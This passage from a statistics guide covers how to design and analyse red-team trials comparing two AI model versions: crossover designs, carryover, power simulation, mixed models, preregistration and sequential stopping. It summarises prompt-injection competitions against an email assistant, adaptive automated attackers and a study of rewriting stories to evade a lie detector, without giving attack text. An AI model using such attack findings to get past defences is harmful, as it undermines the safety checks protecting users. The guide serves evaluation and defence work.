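The last two rows assume a correlation of 0.8. Kim's participants took about 11 minutes per attempt. At that pace, 58 people would spend a total of about 210 hours attacking, and 23 people would spend about 84 hours.

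Interleaving ensures that red-teamers have, on average, the same amount of practice when they attack A as when they attack B. This makes the comparison fair, but it applies to attackers who have access to both versions. An attack discovered on A that also works on B counts against B, even though someone attacking B alone might never have found it. This can shrink the measured gap between the failure rates. Interleaving also breaks up campaigns that need many consecutive attempts at one version, so it is best suited to short attempts that each begin a new conversation.

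Separate groups are better when discoveries transfer easily or when the developer wants to know how B would hold up against attackers who have never seen A. An evaluator who is worried about carryover should choose this design before the trial, because choosing it based on a carryover test would bring back the two-stage problem.

A warm-up can reduce the number of extra people that separate groups require. If everyone first attacks a third model, some of the early learning happens before the comparison starts, and the warm-up score provides a measure of skill. The analysis can then adjust for that score, as Senn recommends for characteristics that predict the outcome, whether or not the groups differ on them. If the score explained half of the variance in skill between people, separate groups would need about 38 people instead of 58. The third model should not be A or a close relative of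 it, because practice on such a model could favour attacks on A.

A crossover is reasonable when red-teamers are scarce and the evaluator can limit carryover with fresh attack goals. Suppose there are two sets of goals, X and Y, of similar difficulty. A quarter of the red-teamers attack A with X and then B with Y, and another quarter attack A with Y and then B with X. The other two quarters use the same pairings but begin with B. Each version then gets each set equally often in each period, and nobody can reuse an attack that works for only one goal, though general methods will still carry over. The goals should also be new to both versions, since a developer may have trained B on goals from earlier tests.

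The evaluator should plan rest and session length as well as the number of attempts. People in the study by Kim and colleagues made an average of 4.1 attempts in 45 minutes, so 20 attempts at that pace would take almost five sessions. Crowdworkers in the study by Ganguli and colleagues were faster and could finish at least ten conversations an hour. A crossover could test A and B on separate days, with the same number of sessions, the same breaks and the same time limit on each. People shouldn't be free to stop when they succeed or move on when a version frustrates them, because their effort would then depend on the version.

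Requiring equal numbers of attempts on each version conflicts with good working conditions. Ganguli and colleagues heard from trust-and-safety professionals that strict quotas add to the stress of harmful material, and that paying for time is better. They also found that some workers paid per set of conversations used a template to produce many careless attacks. A reasonable compromise is to spend equal time on each version, pay by the hour and cap the number of attempts. Workers must still be able to stop for their own wellbeing, and the report should include the number who do.

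The instructions also have to stay the same. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, with engagements lasting from thirty minutes to two weeks. It also reports an experiment with 22,500 automated attacks that varied the instructions while keeping the attacker fixed. Instructions with examples were associated with more successes, and instructions with explicit definitions of harm with fewer. The attackers were programs, so the effect on people may differ, but improving the instructions between the two periods could still bias the comparison.

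Medicine has a reporting standard for much of this. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* recommends reporting the number and length of periods, the sequences, any washout, whether the same people take part in each period, and possible carryover. For a red-team trial, the evaluator should also report how many attempts each person made against each version.

### What open competitions leave confounded

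Public competitions attract far more attackers than a developer could hire, but participants choose the order in which they attempt tasks. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) collected 461,640 submissions in *LLMail-Inject* from 839 participants who tried to make an email assistant send an unauthorised message. For each team that succeeded at a task, the researchers counted the submissions before its first success. The table gives the averages for two of the first-phase defences.

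| Level | Text classifier as defence | Language model as defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 157 | 677 |
| 2 | 49 | 225 |
| 3 | 46 | 518 |
| 4 | 55 | 535 |

The drop after level 1 looks like an effect of practice, and Abdelnabi and colleagues observed that teams often worked on one task and then applied what they had learned to others. But level 1 may also have been harder, since for one of the two target models, a smaller share of teams solved it than any other level. In the last column the average rises again after level 2, which practice alone can't explain. The averages also exclude teams that gave up, so they probably understate the difficulty of the hardest tasks.

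These averages are also imprecise. The reported spreads are 669 submissions for level 1 and 214 for level 2 with the text classifier. If those are standard deviations, detecting a difference as large as the one between 157 and 49 with 80 percent power would take about 330 successful teams per level, assuming each level had separate teams, but only 292 teams took part in that phase.

Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also report the share of teams that eventually solved each task, which counts each team only once. On level 4, with GPT-4o-mini as the target, 60 percent of teams got past the text classifier and 32 percent got past the language-model defence. This measure still depends on which tasks each team attempted and how much it had practised.

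Rerunning stored attacks avoids that problem because every defence gets the same list. In a rerun of the first-phase attacks that had triggered the assistant's email tool, the text classifier caught 60 percent and the language model 99 percent, so the ranking was the same. A developer can compare A and B this way too, but only with attacks that already exist. If most of them came from attacking A, the comparison will favour B.

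Dziemian and colleagues came closer to blinded interleaving. In their competition, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Each participant saw the models under random names, and the default model was effectively random. But participants could switch models at any time and adapt successful attacks on one for use on another. Most models had a similar number of attackers, about 130 to 160, but a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results.

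Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so the overall success rate stayed roughly constant. This doesn't rule out a practice effect, because each model's curve combines all participants. Individuals could have improved while skilled people left, newcomers arrived or participants moved on to harder scenarios. Some curves also steepened for a while, possibly because someone had found an attack that could be reused. To measure practice, the organisers would need to plot success against each person's number of earlier attempts, with the model and scenario held fixed.

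The competition's results also show the effect of treating attempts as independent. In scenarios where the model used tools, the success rate was 4.82 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 4.68 to 4.96. An interval that narrow corresponds to about 90,000 independent attempts. If the 464 participants had each made an equal share of these attempts, with an intraclass correlation of only 0.01, the interval should have been about 1.7 times as wide. Unequal shares would widen it further.

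### Automated attackers with memory

A program that records which attacks worked and uses that record to choose the next one is subject to practice effects and carryover, just as a person is. It may learn faster than a person, and it doesn't tire. If it attacks A for a day and then starts on B without clearing that record, the trial has the same flaw as one in which every person attacks A first.

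Unlike a person, an automated red-teaming program can be reset to its initial state. The evaluator can save that state, run a campaign against version A, then restore the state and run a campaign against version B with the same goal and attempt limit. This gives a paired comparison without carryover. Repeating the procedure with new goals and random seeds provides the independent campaigns needed for the analysis.

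If a developer spent weeks tuning the attacker against A, its initial state already contains what it learned there, so restoring that state before each campaign won't remove its advantage against A. The evaluator should reset the attacker to a state from before it was run against either version, or give it an equal tuning budget on each.

Attempts within a campaign are not independent trials. In the computer-use test in Anthropic's September card, an adaptive attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. If the attacker learned from one attempt to the next but started afresh in each scenario, the test contained 14 campaigns per version, not 2,800 independent trials. If it also carried its notes from one scenario to the next, the test contained only one campaign per version.

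A simple outcome for a campaign is whether it succeeded within its budget. Campaigns that never succeed then stay in the analysis, unlike the teams that gave up in the email competition. An evaluator would need about 46 independent campaigns per version to distinguish success rates of 60 and 32 percent, the shares of teams that got past the two email defences. That means restarting an attack program 46 times on each version, or recruiting 92 people if each person tests only one version.

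## Simulating the study before running it

Each formula in the earlier sections deals with one complication, such as repeated runs, judge errors or differences in skill. A red-team trial has all of them at once, and they interact. For example, practice raises the success rate, which changes the variance, and the judge's errors then shrink the gap between the versions. An evaluator can estimate the power by simulation. A program generates results for many simulated studies from stated assumptions, analyses each one with the planned method, and counts how often the analysis detects the difference.

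### Where the formulas stop working

The usual analysis for such data is a mixed model, a regression that estimates the difference between the versions together with the spread between people and between attack goals. Kumle, Võ and Draschkow (2021), in *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models*, say that these models have no feasible formula for power, and recommend simulation. The tutorial *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* does discuss one formula, but that formula covers only a single comparison of two conditions.

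Evaluators often use a formula that ignores the structure of the data. Klem and Peters used two such formulas to plan their comparison of chatbots' apps and APIs. Detecting a rise in sycophancy from 50 to 57 percent required 796 observations per condition, and detecting an odds ratio of 1.30 in a logistic regression required 1,839 in total. Both formulas assume independent observations, but the study sent the same 1,000 prompts through both routes, once through the API and three times through the app. Klem and Peters call the calculations approximate benchmarks, and their analysis did allow for correlation within each prompt.

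Their results show that responses to the same prompt were not independent. If a prompt has probability x of a sycophantic response, the variance between its runs is x(1 − x), and three runs disagree with probability 3x(1 − x). The average variance between runs is therefore a third of the share of prompts on which runs disagreed. The three app runs agreed for 91.4 percent of the moral conflicts and 66.5 percent of the responses scored for softened criticism. Combined with the sycophancy rates, these figures give an intraclass correlation of about 0.87 for the moral conflicts and 0.43 for softened criticism. The 3,000 app responses from each chatbot therefore provided only as much information as about 1,100 independent responses for the moral conflicts and 1,600 for softened criticism.

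Using the same prompts for both routes had the opposite effect. When Klem and Peters compared Claude's moral sycophancy in the app with the API at temperature zero, the 95 percent interval for the odds ratio was 1.95 to 2.48. That implies a standard error of 0.061 on the log scale, compared with 0.085 for independent observations. The formulas also used a 5 percent significance level, but for three of the four kinds of sycophancy the study divided that level among 12 tests. At the resulting level of 0.42 percent, 796 independent observations per condition give only 48 percent power. These errors partly cancelled, but the planning formulas could not have shown that.

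*Panel data and experimental design* (Burlig, Preonas and Woerman, 2020) tests a widely used formula for planning experiments that observe the same people or households repeatedly before and after a treatment. The formula assumes that any two observations of one person are equally correlated, but in real data observations close together in time are usually more alike. Burlig and colleagues used the formula to plan simulated experiments with 80 percent power, then analysed them correctly, without that assumption. With more than five periods before and after the treatment, power could fall below 50 percent. Experiments with only one period before or after had more power than planned, which wastes money.

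Real data gave similar results. In weekly performance records from a Chinese call centre, the correlation between neighbouring weeks was weak, but an experiment planned for 80 percent power with ten weeks on each side had only 51 percent power. For daily household electricity use, the formula gave a sample size of 123 households to detect a 5 percent change, but the correct number was 374.

The crossover formula in the previous section also assumes equal correlation. Suppose instead that, after allowing for each person's average, neighbouring attempts have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with every further step. This could happen if a red-teamer reuses a successful attack for a while and then drops it. The variance of the average of ten attempts is then 2.6 times as large, and the crossover needs 48 people in the main example, compared with 23 under the formula.

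### A model that generates red-team results

To simulate the trial, the evaluator needs a rule that gives every attempt a probability of success. It is convenient to write the rule in log-odds, because effects can then add up without pushing a probability below 0 or above 1:

log-odds = β + δ × v + g + u + w × (v − ½) + practice − fatigue + carryover

practice = P × (1 − 2^(−k ÷ h))

fatigue = f × q

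Here v is 0 for an attempt against A and 1 for an attempt against B. The person has already made k attempts, q of them in the current session. The gain from practice therefore levels off at P, reaching half of that after h attempts, while fatigue grows through a session and disappears after a rest. The program draws g, u and w from normal distributions with mean zero, and the table gives their standard deviations (SD).

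| Term | Meaning | Example | Range to try | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β | Baseline against A | −1.60 | −2.5 to −1.0 | Success rates of 10 to 30 percent |
| δ | Effect of the new version | −0.93 | −0.93 to 0 | Smallest difference of interest |
| g | Ease of the attack goal | SD 0.5 | SD 0.2 to 1.0 | Feffer and colleagues and a study of human and model attackers |
| u | Skill of the red-teamer | SD 0.8 | SD 0.5 to 1.7 | Assumed intraclass correlation of 0.04 to 0.3 |
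| w | The red-teamer's extra success against B compared with A | SD 0.5 | SD 0 to 0.9 | Assumed correlation of 0.5 to 1 between skill against A and B |
| P | Largest gain from practice | 0.4 | 0 to 1.2 | Email competition |
| h | Attempts needed for half the gain | 5 | 2 to 20 | Assumption |
| f | Fatigue per attempt | 0.02 | 0 to 0.04 | Assumption |
| Carryover | Extra effect in the second period | 0.1 after A, 0.3 after B | 0 to 0.5 | Assumption |

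The range for attack goals is based partly on a mixed model that Feffer and colleagues fitted to 20,812 automated attacks. They estimated standard deviations, in log-odds, of 0.27 between target models, 0.21 between areas of risk and 0.14 between instruction templates. An area of risk such as physical harm contains many goals, some much harder than others, so 0.2 is a low value for the standard deviation between goals.

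The upper end comes from *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026), in which people and a language model rewrote true and invented stories to fool a lie-detection program. The choice of story accounted for 21.7 percent of the variance in how far a rewrite moved the program's confidence. On the log-odds scale, where the randomness of a single attempt has a variance of 3.29, an equal share corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.0.

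The upper limit for the effect of practice comes from the email-assistant competition described in the previous section. Against one defence, successful teams needed about 3.2 times as many submissions on level 1 as on level 2. If practice explained the whole difference, it raised the log-odds of success by about 1.2. The true effect is probably smaller, because level 1 may also have been harder.

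For example, suppose a skilled red-teamer (u = 0.8, w = 0) with a fairly hard goal (g = −0.5) has just made ten attempts against A and turns to B in the same session. Practice adds 0.4 × (1 − 2^(−2)) = 0.3 to her log-odds, fatigue subtracts 0.2, and carryover adds 0.1. Her log-odds are −1.60 − 0.93 + 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = −2.03, so she succeeds with probability 11.6 percent. If she had started fresh on B, the probability would have been 9.7 percent.

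An evaluator who sets the baseline β to −1.39, the log-odds of a 20 percent success rate, will generate an average success rate of nearly 24 percent, because differences in skill and difficulty raise low probabilities by more than they reduce them. Multiplying the log-odds by √(1 + 0.35 × V), where V is the total variance of the random terms, approximately corrects for this. In the example, V is 0.8² + 0.5² + 0.25² = 0.95, which gives −1.60 for A and −2.53 for B. The average success rates are then within about half a percentage point of 20 and 10 percent.

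A pilot may not narrow these ranges much. With ten people, an estimated standard deviation of 0.8 is compatible with true values from about 0.55 to 1.46, even if the pilot measured each person's skill perfectly. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows the same problem with artificial data on language models as raters. The estimated variance between models, based on only three models, was 0.077, with a 95 percent interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The variance between runs, estimated from 7,200 ratings, had a much narrower interval, from 0.104 to 0.112. A pilot can therefore measure the randomness of single attempts well, but the evaluator should still try a wide range of values for the spread between people.

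Two tests with the same average score can also differ in how that variance is split. NIST gives the example of two reasoning tasks on which a group of models scored about 83 percent. On questions about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question and varied more from question to question. On questions about logical fallacies, it was the other way round. An average failure rate from an earlier report therefore can't replace data on individual prompts or people.

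### The simulation step by step

1. Choose a design (the numbers of people, goals and attempts) and a value for every term in the model.
2. Draw a skill and a version preference for each red-teamer, and a difficulty for each goal.
3. Assign half of the red-teamers at random to the order A then B and half to B then A, and assign the goals.
4. Go through each person's attempts in order. Calculate the log-odds, convert them to a probability and draw a success or a failure. If people are likely to reuse attacks, raise the log-odds for a few attempts after each success.
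5. Apply the judge's errors, for example by flagging 90 percent of real successes and 2 percent of failed attempts.
6. Remove as many people and attempts as the real study is likely to lose.
7. Run the planned analysis. Record the estimated difference, its confidence interval, the decision, and whether the calculation failed.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 at least 1,000 times. The share of repetitions that detect the difference is the estimated power.
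9. Change the design or an assumption and start again.

Power estimated by simulation has sampling error. With R repetitions and true power p, the standard error of the estimate is √(p × (1 − p) ÷ R). For 80 percent power and 1,000 repetitions, that is 1.3 percentage points, so the estimate is usually within 2.5 points of the true power. Two designs with estimated powers of 78 and 81 percent may therefore be equally good. The mixed-models tutorial uses 200 repetitions to demonstrate simr, a package for the statistics language R that requires only a fitted model and one command. With 200 repetitions, the margin is 5.5 points, which is fine for a first look but not for choosing the final design.

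Tools like simr are convenient for mixed models, but in their basic use they generate data from the same model they then fit, so they can't show what happens when the judge makes mistakes or the analysis leaves out practice. To answer those questions, the evaluator has to write the steps above as a short program.

Pfründer and colleagues, for example, fitted a mixed model to a pilot of 386 attack sequences, each with up to ten tries at one story, and used its estimates to simulate 1,000 datasets for every sample size they considered. They wanted to test whether the gap between human and model attackers depended on the story being true or invented. If the main study reused the pilot's stories, power was 76 percent with 304 sequences, 93 percent with 456 and 97 percent with 608.

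They also repeated the simulation with smaller effects, in case the pilot had overestimated the effect. At three quarters of the pilot effect, 608 sequences still gave 80 percent power. At half, it took 1,216, and at a quarter, no sample size they tried was enough. They ran further simulations with the 262 stories available for the main study and varied the number of topics from 13 to 17.

The study they ran differed from the one they simulated in two ways. They expected to exclude about 10 percent of the sequences but excluded 24 percent, leaving 501 of 660. They also simulated tests at the 5 percent significance level but reported results at the stricter 1 percent level. By the normal approximation, 501 sequences at the 1 percent level give about 85 percent power for the pilot effect and 55 percent for an effect three quarters as large. The lower power did no harm because the observed effect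 was so large (13 standard errors). Evaluators who compare two fairly safe versions can't count on such a large effect, and should simulate with realistic exclusions and the significance level they will report.

### Checking the simulation

A power simulation can run without errors and still model the wrong study. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands chatbots recommend, includes a power simulation that pooled eight prompts and three models. Even three runs of each prompt on each model gave 72 observations per condition, so power was soon near its maximum. But an actual audit compares two conditions for one prompt on one model. A simulation of that design, with five runs per condition and a large effect, gave only 15 to 19 percent power with the planned test. Rerunning the original simulation reproduced every published figure, so the code was not at fault.

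Before using any estimate of power, the evaluator should make the following checks.

**False alarms.** When δ is set to zero, the analysis should declare a difference in close to 5 percent of repetitions. With only 1,000 repetitions, a correct analysis can give a rate anywhere from about 3.6 to 6.4 percent, so the evaluator should run 5,000 or more. The evaluator should repeat the check with strong practice effects and with a large spread between people. Carryover has to be equal in both directions in these simulations, because unequal carryover biases even a correct crossover analysis.

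Running the simulation with every complication turned off lets you check its output against a formula. With fixed prompts, failure rates of 4 and 2 percent, a perfect judge and 1,140 prompts per version, the simulated power should be about 80 percent. If the versions are equal, everyone attacks A first, each version gets 500 attempts, and the only other effect is a jump of 0.4 in log-odds, the program should reproduce the 76 percent false-alarm rate from the previous section. Turning the complications back on one at a time shows which one introduces an error.

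**Bias.** Bias is the average estimate over all repetitions minus the true difference. The example has two true differences on the log-odds scale, and the evaluator has to use the one that the chosen method estimates. A mixed model estimates the difference between the versions for a given red-teamer and goal, which is −0.93. Generalized estimating equations (GEE), the method that Klem and Peters used, estimate the difference between the average success rates of 20 and 10 percent, which is −0.81. Comparing GEE estimates with −0.93 would make a correct analysis look biased.

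**Omitted practice.** This simulation includes a practice effect that the analysis ignores. In the balanced crossover from the previous section, where practice added 0.4 to everyone's log-odds in the second period, the average gap between B and A is −5.8 points for people who began with A and −17.2 points for those who began with B. An analysis that ignores order still gives the right average of −11.5 points, but it treats the difference between the groups as random variation. That adds 5.7² square points to the variance of each person's result, about 11 percent of the total, so the study needs about 11 percent more people. Including order in the analysis avoids this increase. If the groups are unequal, for instance because of dropouts, ignoring practice can also bias the estimate.

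### When unsafe outcomes are too rare for a mixed model

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, tested mixed models on simulated data and on results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks. Mixed models gave similar estimates of accuracy on the wider population of questions to simple averages over the test questions, but with narrower confidence intervals. According to NIST, mixed models rely on more assumptions but also offer ways to check some of them. An evaluator comparing only two versions has much less information about each prompt than 22 models provide, and rare failures reduce it further.

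One problem arises when a version never fails. Suppose 20 red-teamers make ten attempts each against a version, and each attempt has a 1 percent chance of succeeding. Even if the attempts were independent, the chance that none succeeds would be 13 percent. The estimated log-odds of failure for that version then go towards minus infinity, and the standard error becomes enormous. Because the usual test divides the estimated difference in log-odds by its standard error, the difference can come out as not significant even if the other version failed in 30 of 200 attempts.

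The software may also estimate a variance as exactly zero. Pfründer and colleagues dropped the variance between topics from their model of the number of tries for this reason. This probably mattered little, since topics also explained only 2.7 percent of the variance in effectiveness. In a red-team trial, dropping the variation in how people respond to the two versions is more serious. With the variances from the crossover example and ten attempts per version, the standard error would be about 11 percent too small and the false-alarm rate would be 8 percent. With 50 attempts per version, the false-alarm rate would be about 20 percent.

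When the software finds no solution for a simulated dataset, the simulation must do what the evaluator would do with real data, such as switch to a simpler analysis named in advance. Discarding those repetitions would make the design look better than it is, because the software fails most often on datasets with few unsafe outcomes.

For a small crossover, the safest alternative is to reduce each red-teamer's results to the success rate in the second period minus the rate in the first. If the versions are equally safe and carryover is equal, this difference doesn't depend on which version came first. The evaluator can shuffle the order labels among the red-teamers many times and count how often the two order groups differ by at least as much as they did in the actual data. This test needs no normal approximation, and it works however strongly a person's attempts depend on each other.

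GEE is another option if there are many groups, such as the 1,000 prompts in Klem and Peters. Its standard errors tend to be too small with only 20 red-teamers, and its basic form allows for correlation within people or within goals, but not both. Firth's method, a version of logistic regression that pulls extreme estimates back towards zero, gives a finite estimate when one version has no failures, but it doesn't account for correlated attempts.

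A Bayesian mixed model can handle both problems, because its priors keep the estimates finite and the variances above zero. The HiBayES framework fits such models by drawing thousands of samples from the updated distribution. Its developers, Luettgau and colleagues, recommend first simulating from the prior to see whether it implies sensible results, then running four independent chains of samples and checking that they agree.

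The priors need particular care when data are scarce. One example in HiBayES uses a prior that gives the standard deviation between groups of tests a 95 percent chance of being below 0.2. An evaluator who used the same prior for variation between red-teamers would almost rule out the standard deviation of 0.8 assumed here, and would get intervals that are too narrow. Fitting these models is also slow. If one model takes a minute to fit, 1,000 repetitions take nearly 17 hours for each scenario on one machine.

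HiBayES also treats two models as different if their 95 percent intervals don't overlap. For two independent estimates with equal standard errors, this requires a gap of 2.77 standard errors of the difference instead of 1.96, so a study planned for 80 percent power has about 51 percent. An interval for the difference itself is a better basis for the decision. The simulation has to apply whichever rule the evaluator chooses.

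### Choosing people, goals and attempts

With three numbers to choose and several uncertain assumptions, the evaluator could end up simulating hundreds of combinations. A formula can narrow the field first. If N people each make m attempts against each version, spread over G goals, the variance of the estimated difference is roughly

τ² ÷ N + ψ² ÷ G + (σ²A + σ²B) ÷ (N × m)

This is the crossover formula from the previous section with one more term. Some goals benefit more than others from the new version's training, and ψ² is the variance across goals of the true gap between the versions. Adding people does not reduce that term.

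Suppose each red-teamer costs $200 to recruit and brief, each goal costs $100 to write and check, and each attempt costs $10. The table gives the power of six designs under three scenarios. In the expected scenario, B lowers the success rate from 20 to 10 percent, and the gap between versions has a standard deviation of 7.6 points across red-teamers and also across goals. In the cautious scenario, both standard deviations are 11.4 points. In the last scenario, both are 7.6 points again, but B lowers the rate only to 12.5 percent.

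| People | Goals | Attempts per version | Cost | Expected | Cautious | Smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 10 | 10 | $10,600 | 66% | 47% | 42% |
| 24 | 40 | 10 | $13,600 | 78% | 65% | 52% |
| 40 | 10 | 10 | $17,000 | 80% | 57% | 54% |
| 24 | 40 | 20 | $18,400 | 93% | 78% | 71% |
| 40 | 40 | 10 | $20,000 | 93% | 82% | 71% |
| 40 | 40 | 20 | $28,000 | 99% | 91% | 87% |

Adding 30 goals to the cheapest design raises the expected power almost as much as adding 16 people, for less than half the money. Kishore found a similar pattern in the artificial data on raters, where reliability is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between the texts. Five runs of one model with one prompt raised reliability from 0.74 to 0.78, while four calls spread over two models and two prompts raised it to 0.88.

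A sensible rule is to choose the cheapest design that reaches 80 percent power in every scenario the evaluator considers plausible. If those are the expected and cautious scenarios, that design has 40 people, 40 goals and ten attempts per version. If a gap of 7.5 points would also change the release decision, only the last design is adequate. Each person would then have to make 40 attempts, which would take more than seven hours at the 11 minutes per attempt reported in the previous section.

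The table assumes a perfect judge and no lost data. If the judge catches 90 percent of successes and wrongly flags 2 percent of failed attempts, the power of the $20,000 design drops from 82 to 76 percent in the cautious scenario. Getting back to 80 percent takes 46 people, and allowing for the loss of one in ten raises that to 52, at a cost of $24,800. The evaluator then runs the full simulation, including practice, fatigue and carryover, on this design and the ones closest to it, and adds people if the power is still too low.

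## Fixing the plan in advance and reading the result

The error rates calculated so far hold only if the evaluator runs and analyses the study as planned. An evaluator who can change the measure, the exclusions or the stopping point after seeing results will find differences much more often than the significance level implies.

### What to write down before the first run

Kaur asks developers to register the harm categories, target detectable rates, sampling strategy and decision criteria before they decide whether to release a model. This leaves a public record and makes it harder to reframe the result later. A comparison of two versions needs a few more entries. The table gives them for the running example, which uses separate prompts for each version and human judges.

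| Item | Entry | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of single responses that are unsafe by a written criterion | Switching to an any-of-K rate that ranks the versions differently |
| Difference and margin | 2 points to detect, 1 point for non-inferiority | Picking a margin that the result happens to meet |
| Unit | The prompt, run once | Counting repeated runs as independent prompts |
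| Sample size | 1,140 new prompts per version | Adding prompts until the gap becomes significant |
| Order of trials | A and B interleaved at random over the whole test period | Mistaking a change in the service for a difference between versions |
| Judge | Two people who don't know the version, and a third for disagreements | Rewording the criterion until the ranking looks right |
| Exclusions | Blocked requests count as safe; timeouts get two retries, then count as failures | Dropping inconvenient responses |
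| Analysis | Two-sided test of two proportions at 5 percent, with a 95 percent interval | Trying several tests and reporting the smallest p-value |
| Stopping rule | One analysis, after the last response | Stopping at a lucky moment |

The rule for exclusions is easy to forget and can decide the result. Suppose A fails on 46 of 1,140 prompts, or 4.0 percent. B fails on 34 of the same prompts, and a new filter blocks another 285 before they reach the model. If blocked prompts count as safe, B's failure rate is 3.0 percent. If the evaluator drops them as technical errors, it is 34 ÷ 855 = 4.0 percent, and the improvement disappears. The first rate measures the product, and the second measures the model on the prompts that get through. Both are reasonable, so the evaluator has to choose between them before knowing which one favours B.

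Timeouts pose a different danger because failures are more likely to time out than refusals. A detailed answer to a harmful request is usually longer than a refusal, and long responses time out more often. If B has 23 recorded failures and 20 timeouts, its true count could be from 23 to 43. Whatever rule the plan sets, the report should give the number of missing responses for each version.

The developer can make the plan public without revealing the prompts by publishing a cryptographic hash of the prompt file. The hash is a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, so an auditor can later check the file against it. If the plan has to change, the evaluator should say so and report the planned analysis next to the new one.

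Official guidance on this is still new. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers setting objectives, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

### What early looks do to the false-alarm rate

Ordinary tests are invalid when the results influence when the evaluation stops, for example when evaluators test results as they arrive and stop once the difference is significant. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) makes this point and notes that evaluators who pay for each query routinely stop early.

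Suppose A and B are equally safe, and the evaluator tests at the 5 percent level after every 228 prompts per version, up to 1,140. The first look has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Each later look adds a smaller chance because it reuses the earlier data. Over the five looks, the cumulative false alarm rates are 5.0, 8.3, 10.7, 12.6 and 14.2 percent. Five tests on separate data would give 23 percent. With ten looks the rate is 19 percent, and with twenty it is 25 percent. An evaluator who never stopped looking would eventually find a significant difference between two equally safe models. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe studied this problem in a 1969 paper on repeated significance tests, which *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* (2026) cites.

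Group-sequential designs, which come from clinical trials, allow a fixed number of looks at the data and raise the threshold for significance so that the overall false-alarm rate stays at 5 percent. Pocock's version uses the same threshold at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's threshold is very strict at first and close to the usual 1.96 standard errors at the end. The table compares the two designs for five equally spaced looks and 80 percent power.

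| Design | Threshold in standard errors | Most prompts per version | Average if B halves the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One analysis at the end | 1.96 | 1,140 | 1,140 |
| Pocock | 2.41 at every look | 1,400 | about 920 |
| O'Brien-Fleming | 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28, 2.04 | 1,170 | about 930 |

The O'Brien-Fleming design is the better choice for rare failures. It saves nearly as many prompts on average, and it needs at most 30 more than the fixed design. It also makes a mistaken stop at the first look unlikely, which matters because A has only about nine failures by then, too few for the normal approximation. Even nine failures against none is a gap of just three standard errors. If the versions are equally safe, neither design is likely to save any prompts, because the study will almost always run to its last look.

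Stopping early also exaggerates the difference. The Pocock design stops at its first look, after 280 prompts per version, only if the observed gap is at least about 3.5 points, although the true gap is 2 points.

Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, brought Pocock's method to model evaluation. They analysed results from 206 vision-language models in batches of 100 examples, and allowed testing to stop for a significant difference, a difference inside an equivalence margin, or little chance of finding a meaningful one. Their reported saving of 80 percent comes from a different task, estimating one model's score to within 2.5 points, which is too wide an interval to resolve a 2-point difference. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) warns that comparing models with similar scores may still take almost the full benchmark. In *Rank Confidence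 Sequences* (2026), deciding which of 395 models belonged in the top three took 6.2 percent of the full evaluation, but deciding this among only the twenty best, whose scores were closer together, took 31 percent.

### Tests that allow any stopping time

A group-sequential plan has to fix the number of looks at the data in advance. Anytime-valid tests let the evaluator look after every response and stop for any reason, including running out of budget. The matching interval is a confidence sequence. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines this as a series of sets that keeps its stated coverage over the whole run. The latest set is therefore still valid whenever the evaluator stops.

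An evaluator can build such a test by betting against the null hypothesis. The evaluator starts with a wealth of 1 and sends both versions the same prompts. Whenever A alone fails, the wealth grows by half, and whenever B alone fails, it shrinks by half. If the versions are equally safe, the two outcomes are equally likely and the average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 1, so the evaluator can't expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the wealth then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. An evaluator who also runs the opposite bet, in case B is worse, has to wait until one bet's wealth reaches 40.

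In the running example, 767 shared prompts should give about 30 disagreements, split 23 to 7. The wealth is then 1.5²³ × 0.5⁷ = 88, which is more than enough. A split of 21 to 9, just significant in the fixed design, gives only about 10. For 80 percent power, the evaluator must be ready to run roughly 1,030 shared prompts, a third more than the fixed design, although the average study would stop before 700. These numbers assume a bet that suits the true difference, and the test takes longer if the bet is badly chosen. In practice, the evaluator adjusts each bet using only earlier results.

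Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, apply the idea to nearly the same problem. Their method, SOLD, tests whether an update raised accuracy, lowered it or changed it by no more than a tolerance, and stops when the evidence for one of the three is strong enough. A model judge scores every prompt, and people label selected prompts one at a time. Zhou and colleagues found that the obvious approach of labelling the prompts on which the judge is unsure can be counterproductive. A prompt with a small chance of selection gets a large weight if selected, so a single surprise there could ruin the bettor, and all bets have to stay small. In one comparison, the standard variance-minimising method needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3 to 99.9 percent.

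SOLD needed fewer labels than every alternative in simulations and on two question-answering datasets. The reduction may not be as large on safety tests, where the judge confidently rates nearly every response as safe. The guarantee also covers only the test's pool of prompts, not the wider population.

### Twelve harm categories

Safety reports usually give more than one failure rate. If an evaluator tests twelve independent categories of harm separately at the 5 percent level, and the versions are equally safe in all of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46 percent. Positive correlation between categories usually lowers this chance, but it stays well above 5 percent unless the categories are nearly duplicates.

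The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here giving 0.42 percent each. The threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.87 standard errors, and the sample size rises by

(2.87 + 0.84)² ÷ (1.96 + 0.84)² = 1.75

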